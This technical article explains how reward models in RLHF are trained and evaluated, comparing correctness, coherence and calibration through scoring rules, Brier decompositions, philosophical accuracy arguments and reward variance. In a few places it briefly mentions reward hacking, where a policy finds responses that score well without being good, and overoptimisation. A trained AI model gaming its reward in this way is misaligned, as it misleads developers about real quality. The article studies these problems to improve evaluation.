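# Should reward models be judged by correctness, coherence or calibration?

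## What does a reward model do, and what are the three criteria?

A reward model scores a language model's responses so that training can push the language model towards responses with higher scores. It is the central part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to turn a model that merely continues text into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer, so a reward model learns from many such choices to score any new answer.

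During reinforcement learning, the reward model's score replaces human judgments, so a developer needs a way to tell a good reward model from a bad one. The developer can check whether its verdicts are right (correctness), whether they are consistent with one another (coherence), or whether its predicted probabilities match real frequencies (calibration).

### From preference labels to a trained policy

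In reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever chooses the actions. Here the policy is the language model, which assigns a probability to each response it could give to a prompt. RLHF usually starts from a model that has already learned to imitate examples of good responses, and this starting model is the reference policy.

Training a reward model starts with collecting preference labels, which record which of two responses a person preferred. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic did this. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a model and saw two candidate replies at each turn. Those working on helpfulness picked the more helpful and honest reply. Those working on harmlessness tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply,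 and the other reply counted as the preferred one. The researchers deliberately let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

The second step is to fit a reward model to the labels. Take a prompt that will serve for the rest of this section: a coat costs £50, a shop cuts the price by 20% and later raises it by 20%, and the user wants to know the new price. Response A works through the two changes and arrives at £48. Response B explains in a friendly tone that a rise of 20% undoes a cut of 20%, so the coat costs £50 again. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links scores to choices. It assumes that the probability of preferring one response depends only on the difference between the two scores:

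$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses, $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that the person prefers $y_1$. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.6, the difference is 1.4, and the predicted probability that a person prefers A is about 0.80. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5.

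Fitting means adjusting the reward model's weights, $\phi$, until the recorded choices come out as probable as possible. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *REWARDBENCH 2*, a benchmark for reward models, give the standard loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\big(1 + e^{\,r_\phi(x,y^-) - r_\phi(x,y^+)}\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference labels, $y^+$ is the chosen response, $y^-$ is the rejected one, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average. With the scores above, the coat pair adds a loss of 0.22 if the labeller chose A and 1.62 if the labeller chose B.

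Both formulas depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt changes neither the probabilities nor the loss. A score of 2.0 therefore has no meaning on its own, and it may not indicate the same quality as a 2.0 on another prompt. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) lists this as one reason learned rewards are fragile.

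In the third step, the policy trains against the reward model. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, write the quantity that training tries to make as large as possible in this form:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{S}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

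The weights of the policy are $\theta$, $\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)$ is its distribution over responses to $x$, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of training prompts. The first term inside the brackets is the average score of the policy's responses. The second penalises drift from the reference policy. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over responses drawn from the policy. It is zero when the two distributions are the same, and it grows as the policy gives more probability to responses that are rare under the reference policy. The number $\lambda \geq 0$ sets how strong the penalty is. The penalty helps to preserve what the model learned earlier, and it keeps the policy closer to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores have some basis.

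Training algorithms work from samples because no computer can average over every possible response. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's runs, each training step drew eight responses to each of 32 prompts. The reward model scored every response, and the algorithm, a variant of GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), subtracted the average score for that prompt. It then made above-average responses more probable and below-average ones less so. After 100 steps the reward model had scored 25,600 responses from a policy that kept changing. This differs from scoring a fixed set of pairs, so Bai and colleagues took new policies back to the crowdworkers and updated the reward model roughly every week.

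### What supplies the reward in 2026

The $r$ in the objective can be anything that turns a response into a number. The fitted model described above is a scalar scorer, a language model that outputs a single score. Agnihotri and Kapoor still call these Bradley–Terry scorers the default. A scalar scorer takes little compute to run, but its output includes no explanation, so a developer who finds a strange score has little to inspect.

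A generative reward model writes an assessment before it gives a verdict. It can grade one response or compare two. Writing assessments makes training more expensive, because the most accurate models write long critiques, often several per response, and these take up a large share of each training step.

Many generative judges now work from a rubric, a list of criteria with weights. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training agents that write research reports, shows the arithmetic. A language model scores the report on each criterion from 0 to 4, the method rescales that to a number $s_k$ between 0 and 1, and the reward is the weighted mean

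$$R(y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, s_k(y)}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $w_k$ is the importance of criterion $k$. A report that fully meets a criterion of weight 3 and half meets one of weight 1 gets 0.875. In training, this rubric score makes up half of the total reward, and separate scores for format, citations and use of the search tool make up the rest.

A process reward model scores the steps of a solution. On the coat problem, it should accept "20% of £50 is £10" and reject "so a rise of 20% brings it back to £50". Scoring the steps gives credit for sound work before a mistake, which scoring only the final answer cannot do.

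When a computer can check the answer, developers often use a verifiable reward instead of a learned judge. This reward comes from a program that compares the answer with a key, runs the code against tests, or passes a formal proof to a proof checker. It is hard to dispute, but it covers only what the program checks. It also gives the policy nothing to learn from when every sampled answer is wrong, because they all score zero. Learned judges work on nearly any task, but they are open to reward hacking, in which the policy finds responses that score well without being good. According to Agnihotri and Kapoor, DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, kept neural reward models out of the reasoning training of its R1 model because of hacking and cost.

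Recent technical reports describe combinations of these. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) recommends simple rules or test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, DeepSeek replaced scalar reward models with a generative judge guided by rubrics. The policy itself is the judge, and the same reinforcement learning improves both its answers and its judging. DeepSeek says this approach gives robust scoring and needs only a small set of human annotations. An obvious drawback is that the policy may not recognise its own mistakes when grading if it couldn't recognise them when writing.

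Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, uses generative judges in addition to verified rewards, according to the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026). The judges grade chat assistants, coding agents and search agents on qualities such as helpfulness, level of detail and the appearance of their output. Moonshot uses several alternative rubrics to make reward hacking harder. *Kimi K3* (2026) introduces Moonshot's next model, which was trained with reinforcement learning on general, coding and agent tasks. According to Agnihotri and Kapoor, the judge used in that training writes a rubric and then ranks the candidate responses in a tournament of pairwise comparisons.

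Developers often publish few details about how they grade outputs in training. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, but notes that developers often document them only in part. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI attributes the model's better alignment partly to changes to "our grading during reinforcement learning". Even less is public about calibration. Agnihotri and Kapoor reviewed the reports on DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K2 and Kimi K3 and found no statement in any of them about whether the judge's scores are calibrated.

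### Correctness

A reward model is correct about a pair when it ranks the two responses the same way some standard does. In the coat problem, a reward model that scores A above B is correct by the answer key, since 80% of £50 is £40 and 120% of £40 is £48.

The usual summary figure is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs that the reward model ranks in the same order as the standard. The size of the score difference doesn't matter, so scores of 2.0 and 0.6 count the same as 2.0 and 1.99. Malik and colleagues use a harder version, in which the model must pick the one good response out of four and guessing succeeds 25% of the time.

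An accuracy figure means little unless we know which standard of correctness it uses, and there are several. If most labellers preferred B's friendly explanation, a reward model that prefers A is wrong by the preference labels but right by the answer key. A stricter standard also requires sound reasoning. If A had reached £48 by claiming that a cut followed by a rise always costs the seller £2, its answer would match the key but fail the stricter standard, because that claim is false.

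Some published benchmarks use questions with known true answers, while others measure agreement with the preferences of people or of a language model. Malik and colleagues chose tests with known answers because preferences are partly subjective. Theoretical work tends to pay little attention to this difference. Razin and colleagues follow common practice in assuming that preference data reflect an unknown "ground truth reward", which makes agreement with the labels the same as agreement with the truth. This is a substantial assumption, because real labellers can miss mistakes such as arithmetic errors.

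Accuracy also depends on which pairs are in the test. Benchmarks use a fixed set of responses, often from many models, while during RLHF the reward model scores only the current policy's responses. High benchmark accuracy may therefore be misleading, which is one of several reasons why accuracy has been a poor predictor of how well RLHF works.

### Coherence

A reward model is coherent when its judgements are consistent with each other. Suppose a generative judge sees the coat responses with A first and gives A a probability of 0.8 of being better. If someone swaps the order, a coherent judge still gives A 0.8. A judge biased towards the first response might now give B 0.8, contradicting its earlier verdict. A developer can spot this contradiction without knowing what the coat costs. Coherence is attractive in practice because testing for it requires no labels.

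A judge's preferences can also form a cycle. If a third response, C, says £52, the judge might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores could reproduce. A scalar scorer cannot show order effects or cycles, because it gives each response its own number separately. The move from scalar scorers to judges that compare responses has therefore brought back faults that the older design ruled out. A scalar scorer can still be incoherent in other ways, for instance by reversing its ranking when someone rewords the question without changing its meaning.

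Developers know about the order effect and work around it. In *MatrixReward* (2026), the judge's prompt states that the order is random and that the labels A and B carry no information about quality. Where the judge sees both orders, the method averages the outcomes, so it records a tie whenever the two orders disagree. This removes the contradiction and the bias from the reward, but it can also remove a real difference in quality.

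"Coherence" can also mean a quality of the text, called the logical coherence of a response here. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* uses the word this way when it lists "coherence" with expressiveness and creativity among the criteria for chat and role-playing data in GLM-5. Response B is fairly coherent in this sense. Its premise that a 20% rise undoes a 20% cut is false, but if it were true, the coat would cost £50. A judge could reward logical coherence in every response and still change its verdict whenever two responses swap places.

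### Calibration

A reward model is calibrated when the probabilities it assigns match observed frequencies, which can only be checked over many pairs. It gave A a 0.80 probability of beating B. Across a thousand pairs with that same probability, the favoured response should be the better one about 800 times. If it is better only 620 times, the reward model is overconfident, even though it picked the better response in the coat example.

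A probability can also describe a single response. Agnihotri and Kapoor want a reward of 0.8 to mean that about 80% of the responses with that reward are correct, even as the policy changes. A might then get 0.95 and B 0.05, with no comparison between them. Many rewards look like probabilities but are not. The rubric score of 0.875 is a weighted average of marks, not a predicted frequency. Passing A's raw score of 2.0 through the logistic function does not give the probability that A is correct, because the Bradley–Terry loss leaves the zero point of the scale arbitrary.

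Calibration, like correctness, has to be measured against a standard. If 60 out of 100 labellers prefer the friendly response B, a reward model calibrated to the labels should give response A a probability of 0.40. One calibrated to the answer key should give A a probability close to 1. Both can be perfectly calibrated to their own standards, but they would train different policies.

Malik and colleagues use "calibrated" in a looser sense that doesn't involve frequencies. Their benchmark includes questions with many right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and they call a reward model well calibrated if it gives similar scores to "red" and "green". The test sets two sensible requirements: every right answer must outscore every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers must be wider than the spread among the right ones.

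The calibration of the policy, the model being trained, is separate from the calibration of the probabilities produced by the reward model that grades it. An assistant that adds "I am 90% sure" to its answers is calibrated if about 90% of those answers are right. Neither kind of calibration guarantees the other.

### Why the choice matters

A reward model that measures the wrong thing does more damage in RLHF than it would if it were used only for evaluation. Each update makes responses that scored above average more likely, and the next batch is sampled from the updated policy. A slight preference for friendly explanations, too small to notice in any one score, pushes the policy in the same direction at every step. The penalty for drift limits how far the policy moves but does not correct the direction, since the optimal policy under this objective is the reference policy with each response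 reweighted in proportion to $\exp(r/\lambda)$. Past some point the score may keep rising while real quality stalls or falls, which researchers call overoptimisation.

In their work on Anthropic's early assistants, Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa. The two goals can conflict. In the researchers' example, a user wants help planning a bank robbery, and the more helpful reply is the more harmful one. Policies trained for helpfulness alone were far easier to provoke into harmful behaviour than policies trained for both. A helpfulness reward could have been accurate by its own labels, free of contradictions and well calibrated, and still have pushed the policy that way. Training the reward model on both sets of labels changed what the reward measured, and produced an assistant that stayed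 very helpful and did much less harm.

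## How are correctness, coherence and calibration related?

None of the three criteria guarantees either of the others, as a few invented reward models show, but they are connected. A good scoring rule for probabilities penalises both poor calibration and a failure to tell cases apart. It also gives an incoherent set of probabilities a worse score than some coherent set, whichever response turns out to be better.

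### Meeting one criterion without the others

If a scalar scorer ranks every pair in the same order as the preference labels, multiplying all its scores by −1 produces a scorer that is exactly as coherent but ranks every pair wrongly. A developer without labels could not tell which of the two to use.

Correct verdicts do not guarantee coherent probabilities either. Suppose a generative judge compares the two answers to the coat problem and gives A a probability of 0.8 of being better. When the order is swapped, it gives B a probability of 0.4. It prefers A both times, which matches the answer key, but the two probabilities add up to 1.2. Correctness does guarantee consistent verdicts, but only if the judge is right about every pair in both orders and the standard for being right never contradicts itself. Preference labels from many people rarely meet the second condition.

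Two reward models can agree with human labels equally often and still differ in calibration. Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of two kinds of response pairs. In the first kind, one response has a plain mistake, and people prefer the first response 90% of the time. In the second kind, the responses differ mostly in tone, and people prefer the first response 60% of the time. Always choosing the first response gives the highest possible agreement with the labels, 75%. A reward model that gives the first response a probability of 0.99 in every pair achieves this but is badly overconfident. A model that gives it 0.75 in every pair achieves the same agreement and is perfectly calibrated, because the first response wins 75% of the time overall. However, it cannot tell the two kinds of pairs apart.

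A calibrated judge can also be incoherent. For example, a judge could give the first response its true chance of winning, 0.9 in the first kind of pair and 0.6 in the second, but give the second response 0.25 in every pair when the order is swapped. The second response wins 25% of the time overall, so the judge is calibrated in both orders. But its probabilities for the two responses add up to 1.15 in the first kind of pair and 0.85 in the second, and a coherent judge's would add up to 1.

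A calibrated reward model's average confidence in its judgments equals its accuracy. A developer can therefore tell from that average how often the model is wrong, but calibration doesn't make the model more accurate.

### The Brier score and its parts

The Brier score is the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if people prefer the first response and 0 if they do not. Lower is better. Group the forecasts by value, so that the model gives probability $p_k$ to a share $w_k$ of the pairs. Let $f_k$ be how often the first response wins in that group and $\bar f$ how often it wins overall. Then

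$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (p_k - f_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (f_k - \bar f)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar f(1-\bar f)}_{\text{base uncertainty}}$$

The proof twice uses the fact that the mean of a square equals the variance plus the square of the mean. Within a group, the mean squared error is $(p_k - f_k)^2$ plus the variance of the outcomes, $f_k(1-f_k)$. The average of that variance over the groups equals the overall variance, $\bar f(1-\bar f)$, minus the variance of the group frequencies, which is the resolution.

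The meteorologist Allan Murphy published this decomposition in 1973. *The Comparison and Evaluation of Forecasters* (DeGroot and Fienberg, 1982) derived a similar one for every proper scoring rule with two outcomes. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) extended that result to any finite number of outcomes.

In the example, base uncertainty is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875 for everyone. The other parts depend on the reward model:

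| Probability for the first response (kind 1, kind 2) | Pairwise accuracy | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.6 | 75% | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.165 |
| 0.75, 0.75 | 75% | 0 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| 0.99, 0.99 | 75% | 0.0576 | 0 | 0.2451 |
| 0.99, 0.51 | 75% | 0.0081 | 0.0225 | 0.1731 |
| 0.1, 0.4 | 25% | 0.34 | 0.0225 | 0.505 |

The first four models have the same accuracy, and the first two are also equally well calibrated, but they all have different Brier scores. The overconfident model with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.51 scores better than the perfectly calibrated one that gives 0.75 every time, because its probabilities distinguish close pairs from clear ones.

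The last row is the best model with its forecasts reversed. Its resolution is as high as the original's, because resolution measures how far the groups differ, regardless of direction. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the extreme case, a classifier that is always certain of the wrong answer and has the highest possible resolution. Such a model is useless as it stands but easy to repair with labels. In the last row, replacing each forecast with the observed frequency in its group changes 0.1 and 0.4 to 0.9 and 0.6.

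Calibration error is therefore the easier part to fix. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) argue that calibration alone is a poor test of expertise. They build on a 1998 theorem by Foster and Vohra that a forecaster with no knowledge of the subject can guarantee calibration whatever happens. In their example, it rains on every odd day and never on even days. One forecaster alternates between 100% and 0%, and another always forecasts 50%. Both are calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has a score of 0.25.

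Foster and Hart also show how to gain calibration without losing expertise. Their method replaces each forecast with how often the event happened on earlier occasions when the forecaster gave the same number. In the long run this lowers the Brier score by the full calibration error, even if an adversary chooses the outcomes. The guarantee looks useful for RLHF, where the policy keeps changing, but the method needs the outcome after every forecast, and most responses in RLHF never get a label.

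Because people disagree, all these scores have a minimum that no reward model can get below. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) proves that, for proper scores in general, the expected score is the sum of three terms: miscalibration, available information missing from the forecast, and the uncertainty that would remain for a perfectly informed forecaster. For the model that always gives 0.75, these terms are 0, 0.0225 and 0.165, so most of its score comes from human disagreement.

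### Why the choice of scoring rule matters

These results need a proper scoring rule, one that gives forecasters no reason to misreport their beliefs. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) gives an example. Someone who believes an event has probability 0.6 expects a squared error of 0.24 if they report 0.6 and 0.2425 if they report 0.65. Under absolute error, they have a reason to exaggerate, because reporting 0.65 lowers their expected penalty from 0.48 to 0.47.

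The usual loss for training reward models is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's choice. This is a proper scoring rule, so it rewards both calibration to the labels and resolution. A reward model trained this way can still be badly calibrated on new pairs, for instance because it has overfitted its training set.

Proper scoring rules can rank two imperfect models differently. The logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score. It gives the model with 0.99 and 0.51 an average penalty of 0.579, against 0.562 for the one that always gives 0.75, which reverses the Brier ranking. Bröcker's analysis explains how this can happen. If one forecast carries all the information in another, it has at least as much resolution under every proper score. But poor calibration can outweigh that advantage, and the size of the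 calibration penalty depends on the rule.

### What a low calibration error can hide

Many researchers summarise calibration with expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency. ECE does not measure resolution. The model that always gives 0.75 has an ECE of 0, while one that gives 0.85 and 0.65 has an ECE of 0.05. Choosing by ECE would select the first model, although the second has better Brier and logarithmic scores.

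ECE also depends on how the evaluator groups the forecasts. Suppose a reward model gives 0.72 to half the pairs, where the first response wins 90% of the time, and 0.78 to the other half, where it wins 60% of the time. The model is more confident in the first response in the group where that response wins less often. With ten equal-width bins, both forecasts fall between 0.7 and 0.8. The average forecast in that bin is 0.75 and the observed frequency is 75%, so ECE is 0. With twenty bins, the two forecasts fall in different bins and ECE rises to 0.18.

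Binning also causes problems for Murphy's decomposition. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) points out that the decomposition is exact for forecasts with a limited set of values but not for continuous forecasts, which reward models produce. The paper instead recalibrates the forecasts and defines miscalibration as the difference in average score between the original and recalibrated versions. The parts of this decomposition always add up exactly to the total score. Reporting them alongside that total gives a developer far more information than ECE alone.

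### Why incoherence costs accuracy

The judge in the earlier example gave A a probability of 0.8 in one order and B a probability of 0.4 in the other. Ignoring ties, exactly one of the two responses is better. If it is A, the summed squared error is $(1-0.8)^2 + (0-0.4)^2 = 0.20$. If it is B, the sum is $0.64 + 0.36 = 1.00$. Changing the probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3, which add up to 1, reduces these sums to 0.18 and 0.98. The change lowers the error in both cases, so a developer can make it without knowing which response is better.

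The reason can be seen on a graph with the probability for A on one axis and the probability for B on the other. The two possible truths are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent forecasts form the straight line between them. The judge's forecast, (0.8, 0.4), lies off that line, and the nearest point on it is (0.7, 0.3). By Pythagoras' theorem, moving there reduces the squared distance to both ends by 0.02. Averaging the judge's probabilities for A in the two orders, 0.8 and 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, gives the same forecast. Developers who average over both orders to counter order effects are therefore guaranteed to bring an incoherent forecast closer to the truth, at least if they average probabilities.

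For any incoherent forecast, there is a coherent one that gets a lower penalty in every possible case, and no coherent forecast can be beaten this way. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti proved this for the Brier score, and Predd and colleagues proved it for every continuous proper scoring rule and any finite list of events. In their proof, the coherent forecasts are the weighted averages of the possible outcomes, and each scoring rule defines its own measure of distance. The coherent forecast nearest to the incoherent one by that measure is the one with the lower penalty.

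The result can reverse under an improper rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* gives an example that also works for three responses of which exactly one is best. A coherent judge that gives each response a probability of one third has a total absolute error of 4/3. An incoherent judge that gives each a probability of 0 has a total absolute error of 1, whichever response is best.

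The theorem guarantees only that some coherent forecasts are better than the incoherent one. For the judge above, those forecasts give A a probability between about 0.68 and 0.71. Other coherent forecasts can be much worse. A judge that gives A 0.1 and B 0.9 is coherent, but if A is better, its summed error is 1.62, about eight times that of the incoherent judge. A forecast in the 0.68 to 0.71 range may not be the best correction either. If the developer knows that the judge is reliable in the first order and biased in the second, 0.8 and 0.2 would be the sensible correction, even though it scores worse than the original if B turns out to be better.

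The theorem also applies only to probabilities. If a judge earns points only for correct verdicts, the same argument can fail to rule out even a preference cycle, because no ordering of three responses scores at least as well as the cycle in every case.

### Is accuracy the basic aim?

Philosophers also use the dominance theorem to explain why anyone's degrees of belief, or credences, should obey the laws of probability. In 1998 James Joyce argued that accuracy is enough to explain it. His premises are that accuracy is the only basic source of value in a credence, a view called veritism, and that it is irrational to hold credences when others are certain to be more accurate. A dominance theorem then rules out incoherent credences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Consequentialism* places this work among views that derive the rules for believing from what is good in a belief.

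On this view, coherence matters because incoherence reduces accuracy, and calibration matters because it is part of accuracy. Richard Pettigrew splits the inaccuracy of a set of credences into the distance between the credences and a calibrated version of them, and the distance between that version and the truth, much as the Brier decomposition does.

Bas van Fraassen and Abner Shimony started from calibration instead. They argued that credences should at least be able to match the frequencies in some possible world, and that only coherent ones can. Joyce and others objected that a better calibrated credence can be further from the truth. Suppose a coin lands heads on the first of 1,000 tosses and tails on all the rest. A credence of 0.001 in heads on the first toss is perfectly calibrated, while 0.993 is not, even though 0.993 is closer to the truth. Defenders of calibration can reply that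 this begs the question, because they never accepted that credences should aim at the truth of single claims.

A harder problem is deciding which claims to group together when assessing calibration. If someone has a credence of one third that each of three coin tosses will land heads, it seems good for them if one does. It is much less clear why someone with the same credence in each of three unrelated claims, about Ghana's capital, a tennis player and a novel, should hope that exactly one is true. The same problem arises for reward models when an evaluator pools arithmetic questions with poems.

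Some philosophers value coherence for its own sake, but veritists reply that the dominance theorem already explains its value. Dawid (1982) proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* that a coherent forecaster who updates on the evidence must expect to be well calibrated. The forecaster expects this whether or not it is true, so even a coherent forecaster's predictions need to be checked against outcomes.

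The best-known objection to veritism, raised by Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson in 2012, is that pursuing accuracy can conflict with following the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) gives their example. You know that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, and your credences are 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails. Every set of credences that is sure to have a better Brier score moves heads away from 0.7, the value your evidence supports. Veritists reply that accuracy can also justify following the evidence. Pettigrew uses a related argument to show that credences should match known chances, since credences that break this rule have lower expected accuracy under every possible chance. Meacham doubts that accuracy alone can justify all the rules about evidence. The objection matters for reward models because a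 developer who knows why a judge is inconsistent should use that knowledge rather than simply move to the nearest coherent numbers.

Aaron Bronfman also objected that different scoring rules may favor different replacements for a belief, and a replacement that is safe under one rule may be risky under another, so perhaps it is reasonable to keep the original belief. One reply is that a rule can show that a belief is flawed without identifying a unique correction. The problem does not arise for the judge in the example, because switching to 0.7 and 0.3 would improve its score whatever the outcome, under both the Brier and the logarithmic rule.

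The strongest objection for RLHF concerns forecasts that affect what they predict. In cases like those Hilary Greaves and Michael Caie discuss, a mind reader makes a claim true if your credences are exactly 0.8 in it and 0.1 in its negation. Otherwise, the mind reader makes it false if your credence in it is above 0.5 and true if it is 0.5 or lower. The most accurate credences you can hold are then 0.8 and 0.1, which are incoherent because they don't sum to 1. Joyce and Pettigrew accept this and limit the argument to cases where beliefs don't influence the facts. Jason Konek and Ben Levinstein hold that dominance still applies to beliefs, even if it fails for actions, while Caie thinks such cases undermine the whole argument. A fixed set of labelled pairs meets Joyce and Pettigrew's condition, but RLHF doesn't, because the reward model's scores change which responses the policy writes next.

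Maximizing accuracy also does not require plain beliefs to be consistent. Suppose each true belief earns one point and each false one loses two. In a fair lottery with four tickets and one winner, believing that each ticket will lose is inconsistent, but it is certain to earn 3 − 2 = 1 point, while having no opinion earns 0. Shoaibi argues more broadly that veritists cannot explain why beliefs should be logically consistent. The link between coherence and accuracy is therefore stronger for judges that output probabilities than for judges that only pick a preferred response.

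### Calibration for more than two responses

So far every forecast has been about a pair, but training often compares many responses to the same prompt. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, work out what calibration means for a model that gives a probability to every possible ranking. They define several versions:

- Full-rank calibration looks at all cases where the model gives the same probabilities to all the rankings, and requires the observed frequencies to match them.
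- Sub-*k* calibration requires this for the order of any *k* items. With *k* = 2 it is pairwise calibration.
- Top-*k* calibration requires it for which items come in the first *k* places, and in what order.
- Rankwise calibration takes one ranking at a time and pools all cases where the model gave it the same probability, whatever it gave the others.

Full-rank calibration implies all the rest. None of the rest implies full-rank calibration, and sub-*k* and top-*k* calibration do not imply each other.

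Their counterexample for pairs uses only three items. All six rankings are equally common, so each has a true probability of 1/6. The model gives 1/3 each to the ranking 1, 2, 3 and its reverse, and 1/12 to each of the other four. For any two items, the model's probabilities for the rankings that put one ahead of the other add up to 1/2, which is correct. The model is therefore calibrated for every pair, even though its probability for every ranking is wrong. It also gives item 2 a probability of only 1/6 of coming first, when the true probability is 1/3.

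A scalar scorer could not produce those forecasts, because the Plackett–Luce model, the standard extension of Bradley–Terry to rankings, gives every ranking the same probability when all pairs are even. But the scorer can make the opposite mistake. Suppose two large groups of people have opposite tastes, so that the ranking 1, 2, 3 and its reverse each occur a third of the time and the other four are rare. A scorer that gives all three responses equal scores is calibrated for every pair but misses the division completely. Thies and colleagues prove that pairwise calibration is weaker than full-rank calibration for Plackett–Luce models too.

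They also found this gap in real data on film ratings and political preferences. A method that learned each pair separately was the best calibrated on pairs, but was poorly calibrated on rankings when they converted its pairwise probabilities into ranking probabilities with the Plackett–Luce model. Most reward models learn from pairs, so their calibration on pairs is weak evidence about how well they rank a larger group of responses. Thies and colleagues also tested reward models directly by having them pick the best of four responses.

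Full-rank calibration is difficult to measure because ECE becomes almost meaningless. Five items have 120 possible rankings, so most of the probabilities are tiny, and so are the gaps between forecast and frequency. The film data cover 15 films, which can be ranked in more than a trillion ways, but only 260 of those rankings occurred. ECE stayed close to zero even when Thies and colleagues computed it on only the most common ones. A low ECE on long rankings may therefore only mean that there were too many possible rankings. Thies and colleagues suggest testing the model on pairs first and moving on to longer rankings only if it does well on those. An ECE above about 0.1 on pairs already shows that the model is miscalibrated for longer rankings.

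## Does a more accurate reward model train a better policy?

A more accurate reward model usually trains a better policy, but not always. Accuracy is a good predictor of how well a reward model picks the best of several responses, but a weaker predictor of how well a policy trained against it performs. This is partly because many training algorithms depend on how far apart the scores are, while accuracy measures only their order.

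### Reward variance

Suppose the policy is equally likely to give either of two answers to the coat problem, £48 (response A, which is correct) or £50 (response B). One reward model scores A at 2.0 and B at 0.6, and another scores A at 2.0 and B at 1.99. Both rank the pair correctly. Training raises the probability of a response according to how far its score is above the policy's average. For A, that difference is 0.7 under the first reward model and 0.005 under the second, so the second pushes the policy in the right direction but 140 times more weakly.

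Razin and colleagues capture this with reward variance, which measures how widely a reward model spreads the scores of the responses that the current policy is likely to give:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{y'}[r(x,y')]\big)^2\Big] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $y$ and $y'$ are independent samples from the policy, so reward variance is half the average squared gap between the scores of two responses. It is 0.49 for the first reward model and 0.000025 for the second. Doubling every score quadruples the variance, so reward models can be compared fairly only on the same scale. Unlike resolution, reward variance includes gaps between scores even when they don't match real differences in quality.

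Their main theorem says that low reward variance makes learning slow. Let $t_\gamma$ be the training time needed to raise the policy's average reward by a fixed amount $\gamma$. Then

$$t_\gamma = \Omega\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{S}}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]\big]^{-1/3}\Big)$$

where $\Omega$ means "at least a constant times". The bound applies to the reward model's own score and to true quality alike, and it holds at any level of accuracy. In the coat example, the second reward model's variance is 19,600 times lower, which makes the minimum training time about 27 times longer.

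The proof starts from the slope of the training objective. Take the simplest kind of policy, which has one adjustable number, a logit, for each response, and let $\bar r$ be the policy's average reward. At the start of training, when the drift penalty has no slope, the slope for the logit of response $y$ is $\pi(y)(r(y)-\bar r)$. The squared length of the whole gradient is then

$$\sum_y \pi(y)^2\,(r(y)-\bar r)^2 \;\le\; \sum_y \pi(y)\,(r(y)-\bar r)^2 = \mathrm{Var}[r]$$

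because no probability is greater than 1. Low variance therefore means a nearly flat objective. That alone would not prove that training is slow, since a flat start could lead quickly to steeper ground. Razin and colleagues rule this out by showing that the higher derivatives shrink along with the gradient.

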